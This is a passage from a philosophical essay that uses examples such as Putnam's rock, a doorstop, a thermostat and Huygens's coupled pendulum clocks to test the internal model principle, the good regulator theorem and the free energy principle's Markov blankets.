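After the first wave there are two possible waves, two clock readings and two locations, which makes eight joint states. Four of them are the rows of the table. If we take those four as both the good set K and the invariant set X⁺, the rock satisfies all the conditions of the basic abstract theorem, even without coarse-graining. The system never leaves the four rows, because the wave and the clock both change every hour and the location stays the same. No two rows have the same rock state.

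The other four joint states are mismatches, such as a high wave at an even hour with the rock on the seabed. The system never gets from these to the matching states, because nothing corrects the rock. The rock therefore fails Wonham's convergence requirement, as the clocks do. Thobani's weaker version of internal stability also fails for the four detailed rock states, because a high wave corresponds to two of them. It holds once we merge the four states into P and Q.

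### Putnam's rock and the clock-and-dial argument

The dispute about computation from which Thobani borrows his coarse-graining concerns finite automata, which are abstract machines with a finite set of states and a rule for moving between them. Giunti (2017), in *What is a physical realization*, quotes Hilary Putnam's 1988 claim that "every ordinary open system is a realization of every abstract finite automaton". Putnam was arguing against the view that having a mind consists in implementing the right computation, because on that view a rock would have a mind if it implemented every automaton.

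Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the argument using a rock between 12:00 and 12:07 and an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B. Outside radiation and gravity keep changing the rock slightly, so it is never in exactly the same total state twice. We can call its states in each of the seven minutes s₁ to s₇. If we group s₁, s₃, s₅ and s₇ as A, and s₂, s₄ and s₆ as B, the rock goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A, as the automaton does.

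Chalmers objects that this shows only what happened on one occasion. To implement the automaton, the rock would have to go from A to B however it got into A. A slightly different breeze at 12:03 might have put the rock in a state that belongs to neither group. The construction also ignores any states the automaton didn't enter during the run.

Chalmers then shows that a system needs only a clock and a dial to meet both objections. A clock meets the first because it goes through its sequence reliably, whatever happens around it. A dial, meaning any part that stays in whatever position someone puts it, meets the second because we can assign its other positions to runs of the automaton that didn't take place. He proves that every physical system with a clock and a dial implements every finite automaton that has no inputs. Marks on a rock can serve as the dial. Thobani's rock is nearly the same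 device, except that the first wave sets the dial.

Chalmers concludes that automata without inputs are too simple to describe minds. A wind-up toy or a videotape could go through the same sequence of states as a person does over a lifetime without thinking, because neither would have done anything different in different circumstances. Adding inputs helps less than he would like. Suppose one automaton always outputs zero, while another tests whether each input is a prime number but still outputs zero every time. If a device built to implement the first automaton has a dial and keeps a record of every input, it also implements the second, because we can group its growing records to match the steps of the test.

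Chalmers requires states to have parts. In a combinatorial state automaton, each state is a list of components, and each component must correspond to its own region of the physical system and be able to vary independently of the others. In a fake implementation, every component would then have to carry a record of all the components at the previous step. With three components, the records triple in length at every step, and after 100 steps they are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long. No realistic system could do this, though Chalmers accepts that such a system would still satisfy his account in principle. He also worries that requiring separate regions is too strict, because ordinary computers move data around in memory.

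### Does this reply rescue the internal model principle?

Recent work on machine consciousness still relies on replies of this kind. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) holds that a mapping for a single run is not enough, and that computers are useful only because the right transitions would also occur on other runs. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) argues that a rock mapped onto the states of a mind would still not respond to interventions as the mind would.

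The reply is a much weaker defense of the internal model principle. Within the good set, the principle's controller has no input and its state isn't divided into parts, so the definition of an internal model describes exactly the kind of automaton that a clock and a dial can implement.

The rock even passes Chalmers's test for reliable transitions. Suppose that at an even hour someone carries it from the beach to the seabed, which moves it from P to Q. An hour later it is at (odd, seabed), which belongs to P, as the update rule requires. But P now coincides with low waves, so the rock permanently stops matching the waves. The rock has no reliable link to them. If the waves skipped a step in their cycle, a model that tracked them would have to change too, but the feedback condition rules out this response while the system is in the good set.

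We could amend the definition by requiring the controller to have a separate part for each part of the environment. The scratched rock would no longer count as a model of the ten lamps, because it lacks ten regions that vary independently, one for each lamp. The rock on the beach would still pass, since the wave has only one part. A second ring of lamps in another town would also pass if someone started it with the same pattern. Each lamp has its counterpart, and the second ring would behave correctly from any starting pattern, yet the two rings are no more connected than the clocks. Chalmers meant his conditions to establish that a system runs a particular computation, but two systems can run the same computation without either being a model of the other.

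### Does a model have to be usable?

Thobani requires that a controller or a person be able to use a model's predictions, because he thinks mappings are easy to construct. He argues that a person generally couldn't use the rock to predict the waves. We defined the merged states by the waves they go with, so we would have to look at the waves first to know which merged state the rock is in. The alternative is to list all the detailed states that make up each merged state, but Thobani's clock never repeats, so the list would be infinitely long and nobody could store it.

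This argument doesn't apply to the version with even and odd hours, where the list has four entries, two for each kind of wave. A swimmer who missed the first wave could find the rock up the beach, work out from its radioactivity that an odd number of hours had passed, and conclude that the current wave is low. Even with a clock that never repeats, a short procedure can replace the infinite list by reading the time and the record and then applying the waves' rule that many times. But then the procedure contains the model, and the rock supplies only a date and a starting value.

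A person can therefore use the rock, at least in the simple version, so requiring that someone be able to use a model doesn't exclude it. Thobani's other point, that the rock itself does nothing with the correlation, is stronger because an internal model is supposed to help the system that contains it.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, list three conditions for part of a system to represent something during a task. The part must carry information about that thing, the system must use the information to perform the task, and the part must be able to misrepresent the thing. The rock carries information about the waves but has no task, so it fails the second condition. Misrepresentation is impossible under Thobani's general construction, because the rock is by definition in whichever merged state corresponds to the present wave.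 With a fixed four-row table, the rock's state could stop matching the waves, but the mismatch would have no consequences for the rock, whereas in Geiger and colleagues' example a wrong internal state leads to a wrong answer.

A harbour gate can show the difference it makes when a system uses its states. The gate could have a wheel that makes half a turn every hour and a lever that the first wave either throws up or leaves down. A linkage closes the gate in the two combinations of wheel and lever that go with a high wave. The gate's table is identical to the rock's, with the same merged states and the same injective map. But if someone moves the lever, the gate is open when the high waves come and the harbour floods. The gate's states affect what it does, but the principle's two criteria don't cover this because they concern only which states occur together.

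If a model is by definition something that an agent uses, as in Thobani's wording, then a test for agency can't start by looking for models, because we have to identify the agent first. The gate suggests that we can instead test for use by disturbing the correlation and checking whether the system performs worse, but we still have to decide what counts as performing well.

### Running offline, and the enactivist objection

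Thobani mentions another possible requirement, that a model can run without causal input from its target. This is appealing partly because people want models so they can try out actions without taking them. He thinks complete independence is probably too much to require and a weaker degree might be enough. Even with the stricter condition, the internal model principle doesn't guarantee complete independence, because a controller that drifts off course receives an error signal from outside.

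The rock meets the requirement of running offline better than most working controllers do. If we built a wall between it and the sea, its states would keep matching the waves for as long as the waves kept their pattern. The thermostat can't do this. Used alone, then, the offline test excludes the spring but ranks the rock above devices that control something. Passing it also doesn't guarantee the benefit people want from models, which is to try out actions and see the outcome before it happens in the world. The rock changes state once an hour, as the waves do, so it never gets ahead of them.

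Enactivists, who explain cognition through an organism's activity in its environment with little or no use of internal representations, would reject the requirement that models be representations. Thobani cites a 2020 paper in which Ramstead, Kirchhoff and Friston take the good regulator theorem to mean that a controller's dynamics, including its actions over time, are the model. He replies that this notion of a model may be too weak unless enactivists strengthen it in some other way. It also fits poorly with the idea that models let us avoid acting, since on this view the model exists only in the controller's activity.

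Enactivists could answer that the rock is a poor example of what they mean, since it doesn't act. They might count a system as a model only if its own activity maintains the match with its surroundings. This condition would exclude the rock and the two clocks without any mention of representation. But neither criterion of the internal model principle contains it, so enactivists could no longer rely on the theorem to show that a good controller must satisfy it.

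## Can a doorstop be a good regulator with a model of its surroundings?

The internal model principle requires the controller to have a different state for each state of its environment. The older good regulator theorem doesn't, so a controller that does the same thing whatever happens can satisfy it. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) presented the theorem as proof that regulation requires making a model. They hoped it would give neurophysiology a theoretical basis, since a brain that regulates successfully and efficiently would have to model its environment.

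### The theorem of 1970

In the theorem, S is what happens in the system to be regulated, R is the regulator's response, and Z is the outcome, which depends only on R and S: Z = ψ(R, S). For example, when a hunter shoots at a pheasant, S covers the bird and the gun, R covers what happens in the hunter's brain, and Z is whether the shot hits.

Conant and Ashby consider defining success by a set of good outcomes, but their proof uses the entropy of Z instead:

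H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z).

The entropy H(Z) measures how widely the outcomes are spread. It is 0 if the outcome is always the same and 1 bit if there are two equally likely outcomes. A regulator is optimal if no other regulator makes H(Z) lower. Which outcome occurs doesn't matter, so a bolt that always keeps a door shut and a wedge that always keeps it open are both optimal. Thobani reports a reviewer's suggestion that Conant and Ashby may have seen narrowing the outcomes as the hard part and the choice of target as a matter of preference.

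According to the theorem, the simplest optimal regulator's responses are a function of S, so a given event in S always gets the same response. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system.

Suppose a porter has to keep a door ajar in a corridor where the draught is equally likely to blow it shut or open. The table gives the outcome of each response.

| Draught | Wedge the door | Push it towards open | Push it towards shut |
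|---|---|---|---|
| Blows it shut | Ajar | Ajar | Shut |
| Blows it open | Ajar | Open | Ajar |

A porter who always pushes against the draught keeps the door ajar, so H(Z) = 0. Someone watching only the porter could tell which way the draught was blowing. A porter who wedges the door every time also achieves H(Z) = 0, and this response is a constant function of the draught. By the theorem's definition, this porter is therefore also a model of the draught, although someone watching the porter would learn nothing about it. If "simplest" means having the fewest different responses, wedging the door is simpler.

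Thobani makes the same point with a golf putter. S is the location of the hole, R is the angle of the putter, which can be anything from 60 to 120 degrees, and Z is whether the ball goes in. The ground always slopes so that the ball ends up in the hole. A putter fixed at 63 degrees is then an optimal regulator, and its angle is a function of the hole's location, but it doesn't model the hole in any interesting sense. The putter is an even weaker case than the wedge because the slope makes every angle succeed, whereas the porter could have chosen a response that failed.

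### The gap between the title and the proof

The proof first shows that an optimal regulator may randomise only between responses that have the same outcome. Suppose that the porter always wedges the door when the draught blows it open. When the draught blows it shut, the porter wedges it nine times in ten and pushes it shut the tenth time. The door is then ajar 95% of the time and shut the other 5%, so H(Z) is about 0.29 bits. If the porter stops pushing it shut, H(Z) falls to 0. In general, a regulator that chooses at random between responses with different outcomes can lower the entropy by favouring the likelier outcome. The second step is to pick one of the responses that have the same outcome and use it every time. The outcomes stay the same, and R becomes a function of S.

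This shows that some optimal regulator is a function of S, but not that every good regulator is. A porter can also keep the door ajar by tossing a coin each time to decide whether to wedge it or push against the draught, and the porter's response is then not a function of the draught. Conant and Ashby acknowledge such cases and call the regulators "unnecessarily complex". Thobani doubts that they are always more complex to design, since a regulator without noise may take more work to build than one with noise.

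Conant and Ashby also write in the abstract that the regulator will be isomorphic with the system, which suggests a match in structure, but the theorem provides only a function that may send every event in S to the same response. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), which also offers a stronger version, Wentworth says the original title and summary may be the most misleading he has seen on a mathematics paper. Conant and Ashby themselves remark, after surveying the possible meanings of "model" and "isomorphism", that one could seemingly make almost any assertion true by adjusting the definitions.

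Another complaint is that the theorem leaves out ordinary thermostats. A thermostat measures the room's temperature, which is the outcome Z, not the weather that disturbs it. Its setting then changes the temperature it measures next, which creates a feedback loop that the variables S, R and Z don't include.

Conant and Ashby discuss regulators that respond to errors, such as a cow's brain, which increases heat production when the blood gets colder. The cow's skin also senses cold air before the blood cools, and they consider this kind of regulation superior because it can prevent the error altogether. They say the theorem applies equally when the regulator learns of a disturbance only through its effects on S.

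The proof does not apply to the thermostat even if we treat each time step separately, with the present temperature as S, the heater's setting as R and the next temperature as Z. It assumes that the probabilities of S stay the same whichever regulator is used, but a thermostat changes the temperatures that it will face later. Entropy is also a poor measure of how well a thermostat works. The thermostat described earlier takes the room through five temperatures, from 20 to 24 °C, with an entropy of 2.25 bits. A timer that switches the heater on and off at alternate steps could keep an undisturbed room at 22 and 23 °C, with an entropy of only 1 bit, so it scores better even though it would not respond to an open window.

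### Shells and fencers

Ashby had already written about regulators that do nothing. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), he defines survival with the example of a mouse trying to escape from a cat. Some of the mouse's many possible states count as "living mouse", and the mouse always survives if the cat's attacks never take it out of this set. Ashby identifies survival with the stability of a set of states, which is the idea behind an invariant set.

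The book then describes a good regulator as one that stops disturbances from reaching the variables that matter for survival. Inquiry Into Inquiry's *Cybernetics • Regulation In Biological Systems • Selection 9* (2019) reproduces the passage. A regulator can do this passively, as a tortoise's shell does when it reduces blows and bites to almost nothing. Bark, blubber and the human skull are also passive regulators. A fencer without armour instead gets information about each attack in advance and parries it. Ashby regards these as two extreme forms of fundamentally the same thing.

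A shell and a fencer's parry both block disturbances, but the fencer needs more information, because the parry has to change with the attack while the shell stays the same. Under the 1970 theorem, the shell counts as a model of the blows because it is a constant response, like the wedge. Ashby's earlier example of passive defence is therefore a counterexample to the title of the 1970 paper, "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", if "model" has anything like its usual meaning.

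### Coupled machines and attributed beliefs

Virgo and colleagues set out to prove a theorem that covers all good regulators, including those without an apparent model. Their field, artificial life, has produced many simulated agents and robots of this kind. They presented the result at an artificial-life conference in October 2025.

They describe the agent and its environment as two coupled machines. In the notation used so far, the controller has a state w and the environment has a state s. Each time step has three stages:

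1. The controller's state determines its action, r(w).
2. The environment responds to the action by moving to a new state s′ and producing a sensor value o, so e(s, r(w)) = (s′, o).
3. The controller updates its state using the sensor value, so w′ = u(w, o).

Together, these rules give the joint dynamics α(s, w) = (s′, w′). If the room is at 22 °C and the thermostat is on, the action is to heat, the room warms to 23 °C, the sensor value is 23, and the thermostat stays on.

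A controller is a good regulator if K contains a non-empty invariant set, which Virgo and colleagues call the "regulating set". We again write it as X⁺. K can concern the environment, the controller's own state, or both, so the definition also covers an animal that regulates its body temperature.

An observer can use the regulating set to attribute beliefs to the controller. When the controller is in state w, the observer interprets it as believing that the environment is in one of the states that occur with w in X⁺:

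ψ(w) = {s : (s, w) is in X⁺}.

If X⁺ is the thermostat's eight-state cycle, the attributed belief is "20 to 23 °C" when the heater is on and "21 to 24 °C" when it is off.

Not every way of assigning beliefs is acceptable, because the beliefs have to change as a reasonable person's would. Suppose a person knows only that the environment is in one of the states in a set B, takes action a, and observes the sensor value o. The states that remain possible are

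update(B, a, o) = {s′ : e(s, a) = (s′, o) for some s in B}.

Virgo and colleagues also allow the person to forget some of this information, and so to adopt a larger set. The map ψ is consistent if, for every w and o,

update(ψ(w), r(w), o) ⊆ ψ(u(w, o)).

For example, when the thermostat is on, the attributed belief is "20 to 23 °C". After a step of heating, the possible temperatures are 21 to 24 °C. If the sensor then reads 24 °C, that is the only possible temperature left, and the thermostat turns off. The attributed belief becomes "21 to 24 °C", which is consistent because it includes 24. It is a range, even though the sensor gave the exact temperature, because a thermostat with only two states can't retain that value.

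The observer attributes goals in a similar way. In state w, the controller's goal is that the environment should be in one of the states that occur with w in K:

φ(w) = {s : (s, w) is in K}.

For the thermostat, this is always 19 to 25 °C. Virgo and colleagues call a controller a *subjective good regulator* if ψ is consistent, every attributed belief implies that the goal is met, and at least one attributed belief is non-empty. Their main theorem is that a controller is a good regulator, with sets K and X⁺, if and only if it is a subjective good regulator with the corresponding φ and ψ. The model that the observer attributes to the controller is the environment itself.

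The proof matches the parts of the two definitions:

- X⁺ is invariant exactly when ψ is consistent. Invariance means that if s is in ψ(w), then the next environment state s′ is in ψ(w′). Grouping the states s that produce the same sensor value turns this into the consistency condition.
- X⁺ is non-empty exactly when some ψ(w) is non-empty.
- X⁺ lies inside K exactly when ψ(w) ⊆ φ(w) for every w.

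Virgo and colleagues say that the two maps are the two sets "in disguise". The proof is short because it translates a statement about dynamics into a statement about beliefs. Unlike Baltieri and colleagues' result about the internal model principle, it doesn't require the controller to run without input or to observe everything it acts on.

### The doorstop's unchanging belief

Virgo and colleagues test their theorem on a doorstop. The doorstop has one state, one action and one possible sensor value, so there is only one attributed belief, which contains every environment state in the regulating set.

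Suppose the draught changes direction at every step. With the doorstop in place, the door is open 80° when the draught blows it towards the frame and 90° when it blows the other way. The good set contains all states in which the door is open at least 70°. The two alternating states form a regulating set, so the doorstop is a good regulator. The observer attributes to it the belief that the door is in one of these two states. If that is true now, it will be true at the next step, so the belief never has to change. A person watching the door could keep track of which state it was in, but the doorstop has only one state, so it cannot record the difference.

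Adding a second state, "kicked away", wouldn't make the interpretation more interesting. The door shuts when the doorstop is kicked away, so that state never occurs in the regulating set. The belief attributed to the doorstop in that state is the empty set, which Virgo and colleagues call "absurd" because no state of the environment could make it true.

The theorem covers any environment in which the controller would regulate successfully, including one that the observer only imagines. A doorstop in a drawer can therefore be interpreted as having a model of every door it could hold open.

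Virgo and colleagues call the doorstop's model trivial because the attributed beliefs and goals don't depend on the doorstop's state in any interesting way. They also reject Conant and Ashby's practical conclusion that anyone designing a regulator must first build a model, since people can make a doorstop without a model of draughts.

Virgo and colleagues put a detective, who questions witnesses and eliminates suspects, at the other extreme. The belief attributed to the detective shrinks as evidence comes in, and the detective's next step depends on which possibilities remain. They describe the detective as highly "intertwined" with the environment, because success depends on complex feedback between the two. They expect many systems to fall between the doorstop and the detective. They think there is much more to say about intertwinedness, but they don't offer a measure of it.

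### What would a measure of intertwinedness need?

Baltieri and colleagues' definition of a trivial model, which Virgo and colleagues cite, is a possible starting point. If we leave out inputs and write m for the state of the model and f for the state of the rest, the separate update rules it requires are

α(m, f) = (α_M(m), α_F(f)).

The doorstop fits this definition because m has only one possible value, so its rule does nothing and α_F describes everything else. But that includes how the doorstop holds the door, so the equation would have the same form for a pebble lying beside the door.

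Read literally, the definition also includes perfect models. If each state of the whole system goes with exactly one state of the model, then f has only one possible value, and the rules separate automatically. This is true of the Aberystwyth clock on the twelve agreeing states, but also of the tracker once it has caught up with its target. Baltieri and colleagues presumably meant to pick out parts that don't interact, but we can't identify those from the states inside the regulating set alone.

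We might instead measure how much information the controller's state gives about the environment. The table shows this quantity for three systems, at a random moment while each is working properly, along with the results of two interventions.

| System | Information about the environment | If we remove the system | If we cut off its input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doorstop | 0 bits | The door shuts | No change |
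| Aberystwyth clock | 3.6 bits | Brighton clock unaffected | No change |
| Thermostat | 0.25 bits | The room gets too cold | The room gets too hot or too cold |

The clock gives the most information because each of its twelve readings goes with a single Brighton reading. The thermostat gives very little because the temperatures that occur with the heater on and off mostly overlap. So a measure based only on information would rank the unconnected clock far above the thermostat, while one based only on the effect of removing the system would count the doorstop as fully intertwined. Of the three, only the thermostat both depends on its input and affects its environment.

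In *The Algorithmic Regulator*, Ruffini (2025) defines a score for each of the first two columns. Both scores use Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that prints a given record. Nobody can compute it exactly in general, but compression software gives an upper limit. The first score, Δ, is how much simpler the record of the world's output becomes when the regulator is switched on. The second, M, is the information the world and the regulator share, measured as the number of bits saved by describing them together instead of separately. Ruffini says the regulator contains a model of the world if M is greater than zero.

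If a random draught blows a door open or shut at each of 1,000 steps, describing the door's positions takes about 1,000 bits without a doorstop. With a doorstop, the door stays open at every step, which takes very few bits to describe, so Δ is close to 1,000. M is close to zero because the doorstop is so simple that it contains almost no information to share. For the two clocks, Δ is zero because the Brighton clock does the same thing with or without the other clock, but M can be positive because the same description fits both clocks.

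Ruffini argues that a large Δ makes a low M exponentially unlikely. He proves that, given the record x, the probability of any particular pair of world W and regulator R satisfies

P((W, R) | x) ≤ C · 2^(M − Δ),

where C is a constant. The doorstop reveals a gap in the step from this bound to his conclusion. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences of draughts, and a doorstop produces the same record with all of them. Any one sequence paired with a doorstop is extremely improbable, but there are so many such pairs that their total probability need not be small. A large Δ is good evidence that something is regulating the door, but it doesn't tell us whether that thing is more like a shell or a fencer.

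### Can a test that everything passes still be useful?

If an observer may choose any good set K, every system is a good regulator, because the observer can let K contain all the joint states, which always form an invariant set. A test that allows this choice doesn't distinguish agents from other systems.

The test does exclude some systems if we fix the good set in advance. A doorstop too light for its door fails, and so does a thermostat wired backwards. But they fail because they regulate badly. By the theorem, a system has a model in this sense if and only if it is a good regulator, so we learn nothing more about a good regulator by finding that it "has a model".

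Virgo and colleagues treat a model as part of a stance an observer takes toward a system, in the spirit of Dennett's intentional stance, rather than as a property the system has independently of an observer. The observer decides where the agent ends and the environment begins, what the agent is trying to do, and how to interpret it as doing so. They suggest several ways to reduce this freedom, such as scoring the choices numerically or studying all of them at once. They also suggest taking the good set from biology, perhaps as all the states in which the system still exists. That would suit Ashby's mouse, but it would also apply to a rock on the seabed, which continues to exist too.

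Their strongest defence is that the system's dynamics constrain the observer's choices. We can't consistently attribute to the doorstop the belief that the door is at exactly 80°, because at the next step the door will be at 90° and the doorstop won't have changed. The theorem can therefore rule out particular beliefs. But an observer can't use it to decide whether to attribute beliefs to the doorstop at all, which someone searching for agents would need to decide first.

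## Are coupled pendulum clocks agents under the free energy principle?

Virgo and colleagues let an observer choose which states count as good. The free energy principle, which began as an account of brain function, derives them from the system's own statistics. Roughly, the states a system usually occupies are the ones it "prefers". The principle's proponents now apply it to physical things in general. Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues write in *The Markov blankets of life* (2018) that we can think of any system with a certain statistical boundary as at least a rudimentary "agent", which optimises the evidence for its own existence. One of their examples is a pair of pendulum clocks hanging from a single beam.

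### Markov blankets and free energy

The boundary is a *Markov blanket*, a set of variables that separates two other sets statistically. Once we know the state b of the blanket, learning the internal state μ tells us nothing more about the external state η, and vice versa:

p(η, μ | b) = p(η | b) p(μ | b).

For a cell, μ might be its chemistry, b the state of its membrane and η the surrounding fluid. The blanket has two parts, sensory states s and active states a. (The letter s no longer stands for the environment.) The theory allows only certain direct influences:

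| States | What their rate of change may depend on |
|---|---|
| External, η | η, s, a |
| Sensory, s | η, s, a |
| Active, a | s, a, μ |
| Internal, μ | s, a, μ |

Each blanket state has a most likely internal state and a probability distribution over external states. If different blanket states have different most likely internal states, an observer can read the internal state as encoding the distribution, which the theory calls a belief. These beliefs include probabilities, unlike those Virgo and colleagues attribute to systems, which are sets of possible states.

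The *surprise* of a blanket state is −log₂ p(b), so rare states are more surprising. Free energy adds a penalty D for inaccurate beliefs:

F = −log₂ p(b) + D.

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the encoded belief is from the correct distribution given b. It is never negative, so free energy is never less than surprise. Suppose a cell's receptors are in a state that occurs a quarter of the time, and food is nearby on 75% of those occasions. The surprise is 2 bits. If the cell's internal state encodes a 50% chance of food, D is about 0.2 bits and F is about 2.2 bits. The cell can remove the 0.2 bits by changing its internal state, which Kirchhoff and colleagues regard as a form of perception. To reduce the other 2 bits, it has to act, for example by moving until its receptors return to a more usual state. *Active inference* is the combination of this perception and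 action. The principle holds that the internal and active states of anything with a Markov blanket change, at least on average, as if to lower F.

### Two clocks on one beam

In the seventeenth century, Christiaan Huygens noticed that two pendulum clocks on a shared beam fell into step. Kirchhoff and colleagues treat the beam as the Markov blanket between the pendulums. Clamping the beam stops the clocks from affecting each other. When it is free to move, they synchronise, and anyone who knows the state of one pendulum can infer the state of the other. Kirchhoff and colleagues therefore call each pendulum a generative model of the other, meaning a set of probabilities that links hidden causes to what the senses register.

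These clocks interact, unlike those in Aberystwyth and Brighton, and a simple model shows what this changes. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the clocks' phases, angles that increase by 2π with each full swing, and let ω₁ and ω₂ be the speeds at which the phases would advance if each clock were alone. The beam slows whichever clock is ahead and speeds up the other, with strength K:

dθ₁/dt = ω₁ − K sin(θ₁ − θ₂)

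dθ₂/dt = ω₂ + K sin(θ₁ − θ₂).

If we subtract the second equation from the first, and write φ for θ₁ − θ₂ and Δω for ω₁ − ω₂, we get

dφ/dt = Δω − 2K sin φ.

If the first clock responds to the second but the second ignores the first, the equation becomes

dφ/dt = Δω − K sin φ.

(Huygens's own clocks settled into opposite swings, which the same equations describe if we measure φ from half a cycle.)

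The clocks lock together if φ can stop changing, which requires Δω to be at most 2K with mutual coupling and at most K with one-way coupling. Suppose ω₁ = 1.05, ω₂ = 0.95 and K = 0.08, which gives Δω = 0.1. With mutual coupling, φ settles where sin φ = 0.1/0.16, at about 39°, and both clocks run at a speed of 1.00. With one-way coupling, they never lock because φ always grows by at least 0.02 per unit of time. The first clock gains a whole swing on the second about every 105 units, or 17 of its own swings. If the one-way coupling is stronger, with K = 0.12, the first clock locks to the second with φ at about 56°.

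Suppose that someone pushes the first of the mutually coupled clocks forward by 0.4 radians. Nearly 60% of the extra gap disappears within 8 units of time, little more than one swing. The pair therefore restores the gap between them after a disturbance, which the unconnected clocks could not do. But the sum θ₁ + θ₂ advances at a fixed rate whatever φ is, so the push permanently adds 0.4 radians to the sum, and both clocks end up 0.2 radians ahead of where they would have been.

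The clocks don't hold the gap at a fixed value either. If we slow the first clock until Δω is 0.05, the gap settles at 18° instead of 39°. A heater without an integrator also settles at a different temperature when the weather changes, so this alone doesn't disqualify the clocks as controllers. But the heater has a set temperature, so we can measure its error. The clocks have no such target, and we could call 39° or 18° correct only because they settle there. If we define a system's good states as its usual states, any system that settles down counts as successful. Mutual influence and recovery from a push are therefore not enough to make a system a controller.

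### Mere and adaptive active inference

Kirchhoff and colleagues ask whether a description that fits pendulums is too broad to explain autonomy, by which they mean an organism's capacity to regulate itself in a changing environment. (Control theorists use the word in almost the opposite sense, for a system that runs without input.) They answer that the clocks perform *mere active inference*, while organisms perform *adaptive active inference*.

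An adaptive system has a generative model that predicts the likely results of different actions. It selects the action with the lowest expected free energy, which means the least expected surprise. For example, an animal that can't swim keeps away from a riverbank without having to fall in first. Kirchhoff and colleagues imagine adaptive pendulums that could jump from beam to beam, looking for beams whose tiny movements revealed more distant pendulums. A real pendulum has no alternatives to choose between. The researchers add that the goal of adaptive inference may be a world so predictable that nothing remains to decide, which would make such inference unnecessary. Their example is the sea squirt, which eats its own brain after attaching to a suitable spot.

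The second kind of inference also involves alternatives and forecasts, and a system can have a Markov blanket without either. So even for these supporters of the principle, having a blanket isn't enough to show that a system is autonomous. Their distinction separates systems that plan from all others. It therefore groups the thermostat, which controls temperature, with the clocks, which control nothing, because the thermostat responds to the present temperature without forecasting.

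One of their arguments for it is weak. They say that the clocks form a Markov chain, in which the past affects the future only through the present, and that such a system is "enslaved" by its here and now. But a complete description of an animal has the same property if it includes the traces that past events left in the animal's brain. Whether a system forms a Markov chain depends on how much we include in its state. Showing that a system plans requires other evidence, such as evidence that changing its forecast changes its choice. The correlation that made each pendulum a "model" of the other could not show this.

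### Is the blanket in the clocks or in the description?

*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, by Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, objects to treating Markov blankets, a statistical tool, as physical boundaries. Markov blankets come from Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of variables with arrows showing their dependencies. A variable's blanket consists of its parents, its children and its children's other parents. In a seven-variable diagram that Kirchhoff and colleagues use, the blanket of variable 5 contains all the others except variable 1, so anyone who knows those five can ignore variable 1 when predicting variable 5. Every variable in such a network has a blanket, whether or not it represents something with a physical boundary.

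Baltieri (2021), one of the paper's four authors, explains in a summary that they call these "Pearl blankets" and distinguish this instrumental use from the seemingly realist one, in which a blanket marks where an agent ends and its environment begins. Finding a blanket in a good model of a system does not by itself show that the system has such a boundary.

The phase equations for two coupled clocks predict whether the clocks lock, but have no variable for the beam. In that description the clocks act on each other directly, and no Markov blanket separates them. If we add the beam as a variable, a blanket may appear, even though the clocks have not changed. A realist can reasonably reply that the beam exists and that the fuller description is better, but the modeller still has to decide whether the beam belongs to one clock, both or neither.

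*A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (Seth, Korbak and Tschantz, 2022) accepts the warning but places the instrumental and realist readings on a continuum, whereas Bruineberg and colleagues draw a sharp line between them. Two other commentaries are more critical of the principle. *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022) argues that the flexible definition obscures the difference between inference from observation and inference from intervention, and puts the blanket "in the eye of the beholder". *The emperor has no blanket!* (2022) argues that realist blankets don't achieve what proponents want them to, even if we accept them as a theoretical construct. The clocks support the point about intervention. We know that the beam connects them because we can clamp it and watch them drift apart, and a table of correlations would not have shown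 us that connection.

### Two definitions that come apart

*A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2020) shows that the formal definition of a Markov blanket varies between papers. Some define it by which variables influence which, as in the table above, and others by statistical independence. The critique proves with counterexamples that neither condition implies the other.

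A radiator whose temperature drifts at random, with a slow thermometer on each side, shows why. The thermometers affect neither each other nor the radiator, so by the first definition the radiator is a blanket between them. But both thermometers lag, so their readings depend partly on earlier radiator temperatures, which the present temperature doesn't determine. If all three relax equally fast and receive independent random disturbances of equal strength, the correlation between the thermometers is 0.33 overall and 0.20 among moments when the radiator is at the same temperature. The second definition requires the latter to be zero.

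Biehl and colleagues also find a gap in the step to Bayesian beliefs. The original argument goes from a proof that D has zero slope to the conclusion that D is zero, which would make the encoded belief correct. But zero slope only means that D is constant, and it could be 0.2 bits throughout. They stress that their objections don't affect models that assume a free-energy-minimising agent from the start, and don't show that the general idea is worthless. Biehl and Baltieri later worked on the 2025 theorems about regulators and internal models, in which beliefs are explicitly an observer's interpretation.

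Some versions of the theory rule out *solenoidal* coupling between certain groups of states. Solenoidal flow is the part of a system's motion that circulates rather than moving towards likelier states. Biehl and colleagues prove that this restriction, together with the table of influences, leaves a chain (external, sensory, active, internal) in which each group interacts only with its neighbours. The sensory states no longer act directly on the internal ones, nor the active states on the external ones, so it is doubtful whether the names "sensory" and "active" still fit.

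### Why the theory favours symmetric coupling

*How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues, 2021) examines how often the theory's conditions hold in the simplest suitable systems, which are linear and weakly coupled, with random noise. The conditions fail for most parameter settings. The solenoidal coupling disappears only if each group of states acts on its neighbour exactly as strongly as the neighbour acts on it. Aguilera and colleagues consider this symmetry highly unusual for living things, which depend on asymmetric exchanges of matter and energy with their surroundings. Clocks are not linear systems, so the result doesn't strictly apply to them, but two equal clocks that push on one beam look more like the symmetric case than an animal does.

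Their second objection is that the theory predicts only the average rate at which the external state changes, taken over all the moments when the blanket is in a given state. Such an average can miss the actual motion. For example, a pendulum passes the midpoint of its swing moving left half the time and right half the time, so its average velocity there is zero, even though it never stops there.

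On a strict reading of the principle, this average has to match the actual change in the most likely external state. With weak coupling, Aguilera and colleagues find that it does so only when there is no noise and the agent observes its environment without affecting it. One-way influence is an odd requirement for a theory of action, and it conflicts with the requirement that the coupling be symmetric. If the blanket doesn't affect the environment, symmetry means that the environment doesn't affect the blanket either, so there is nothing to infer.

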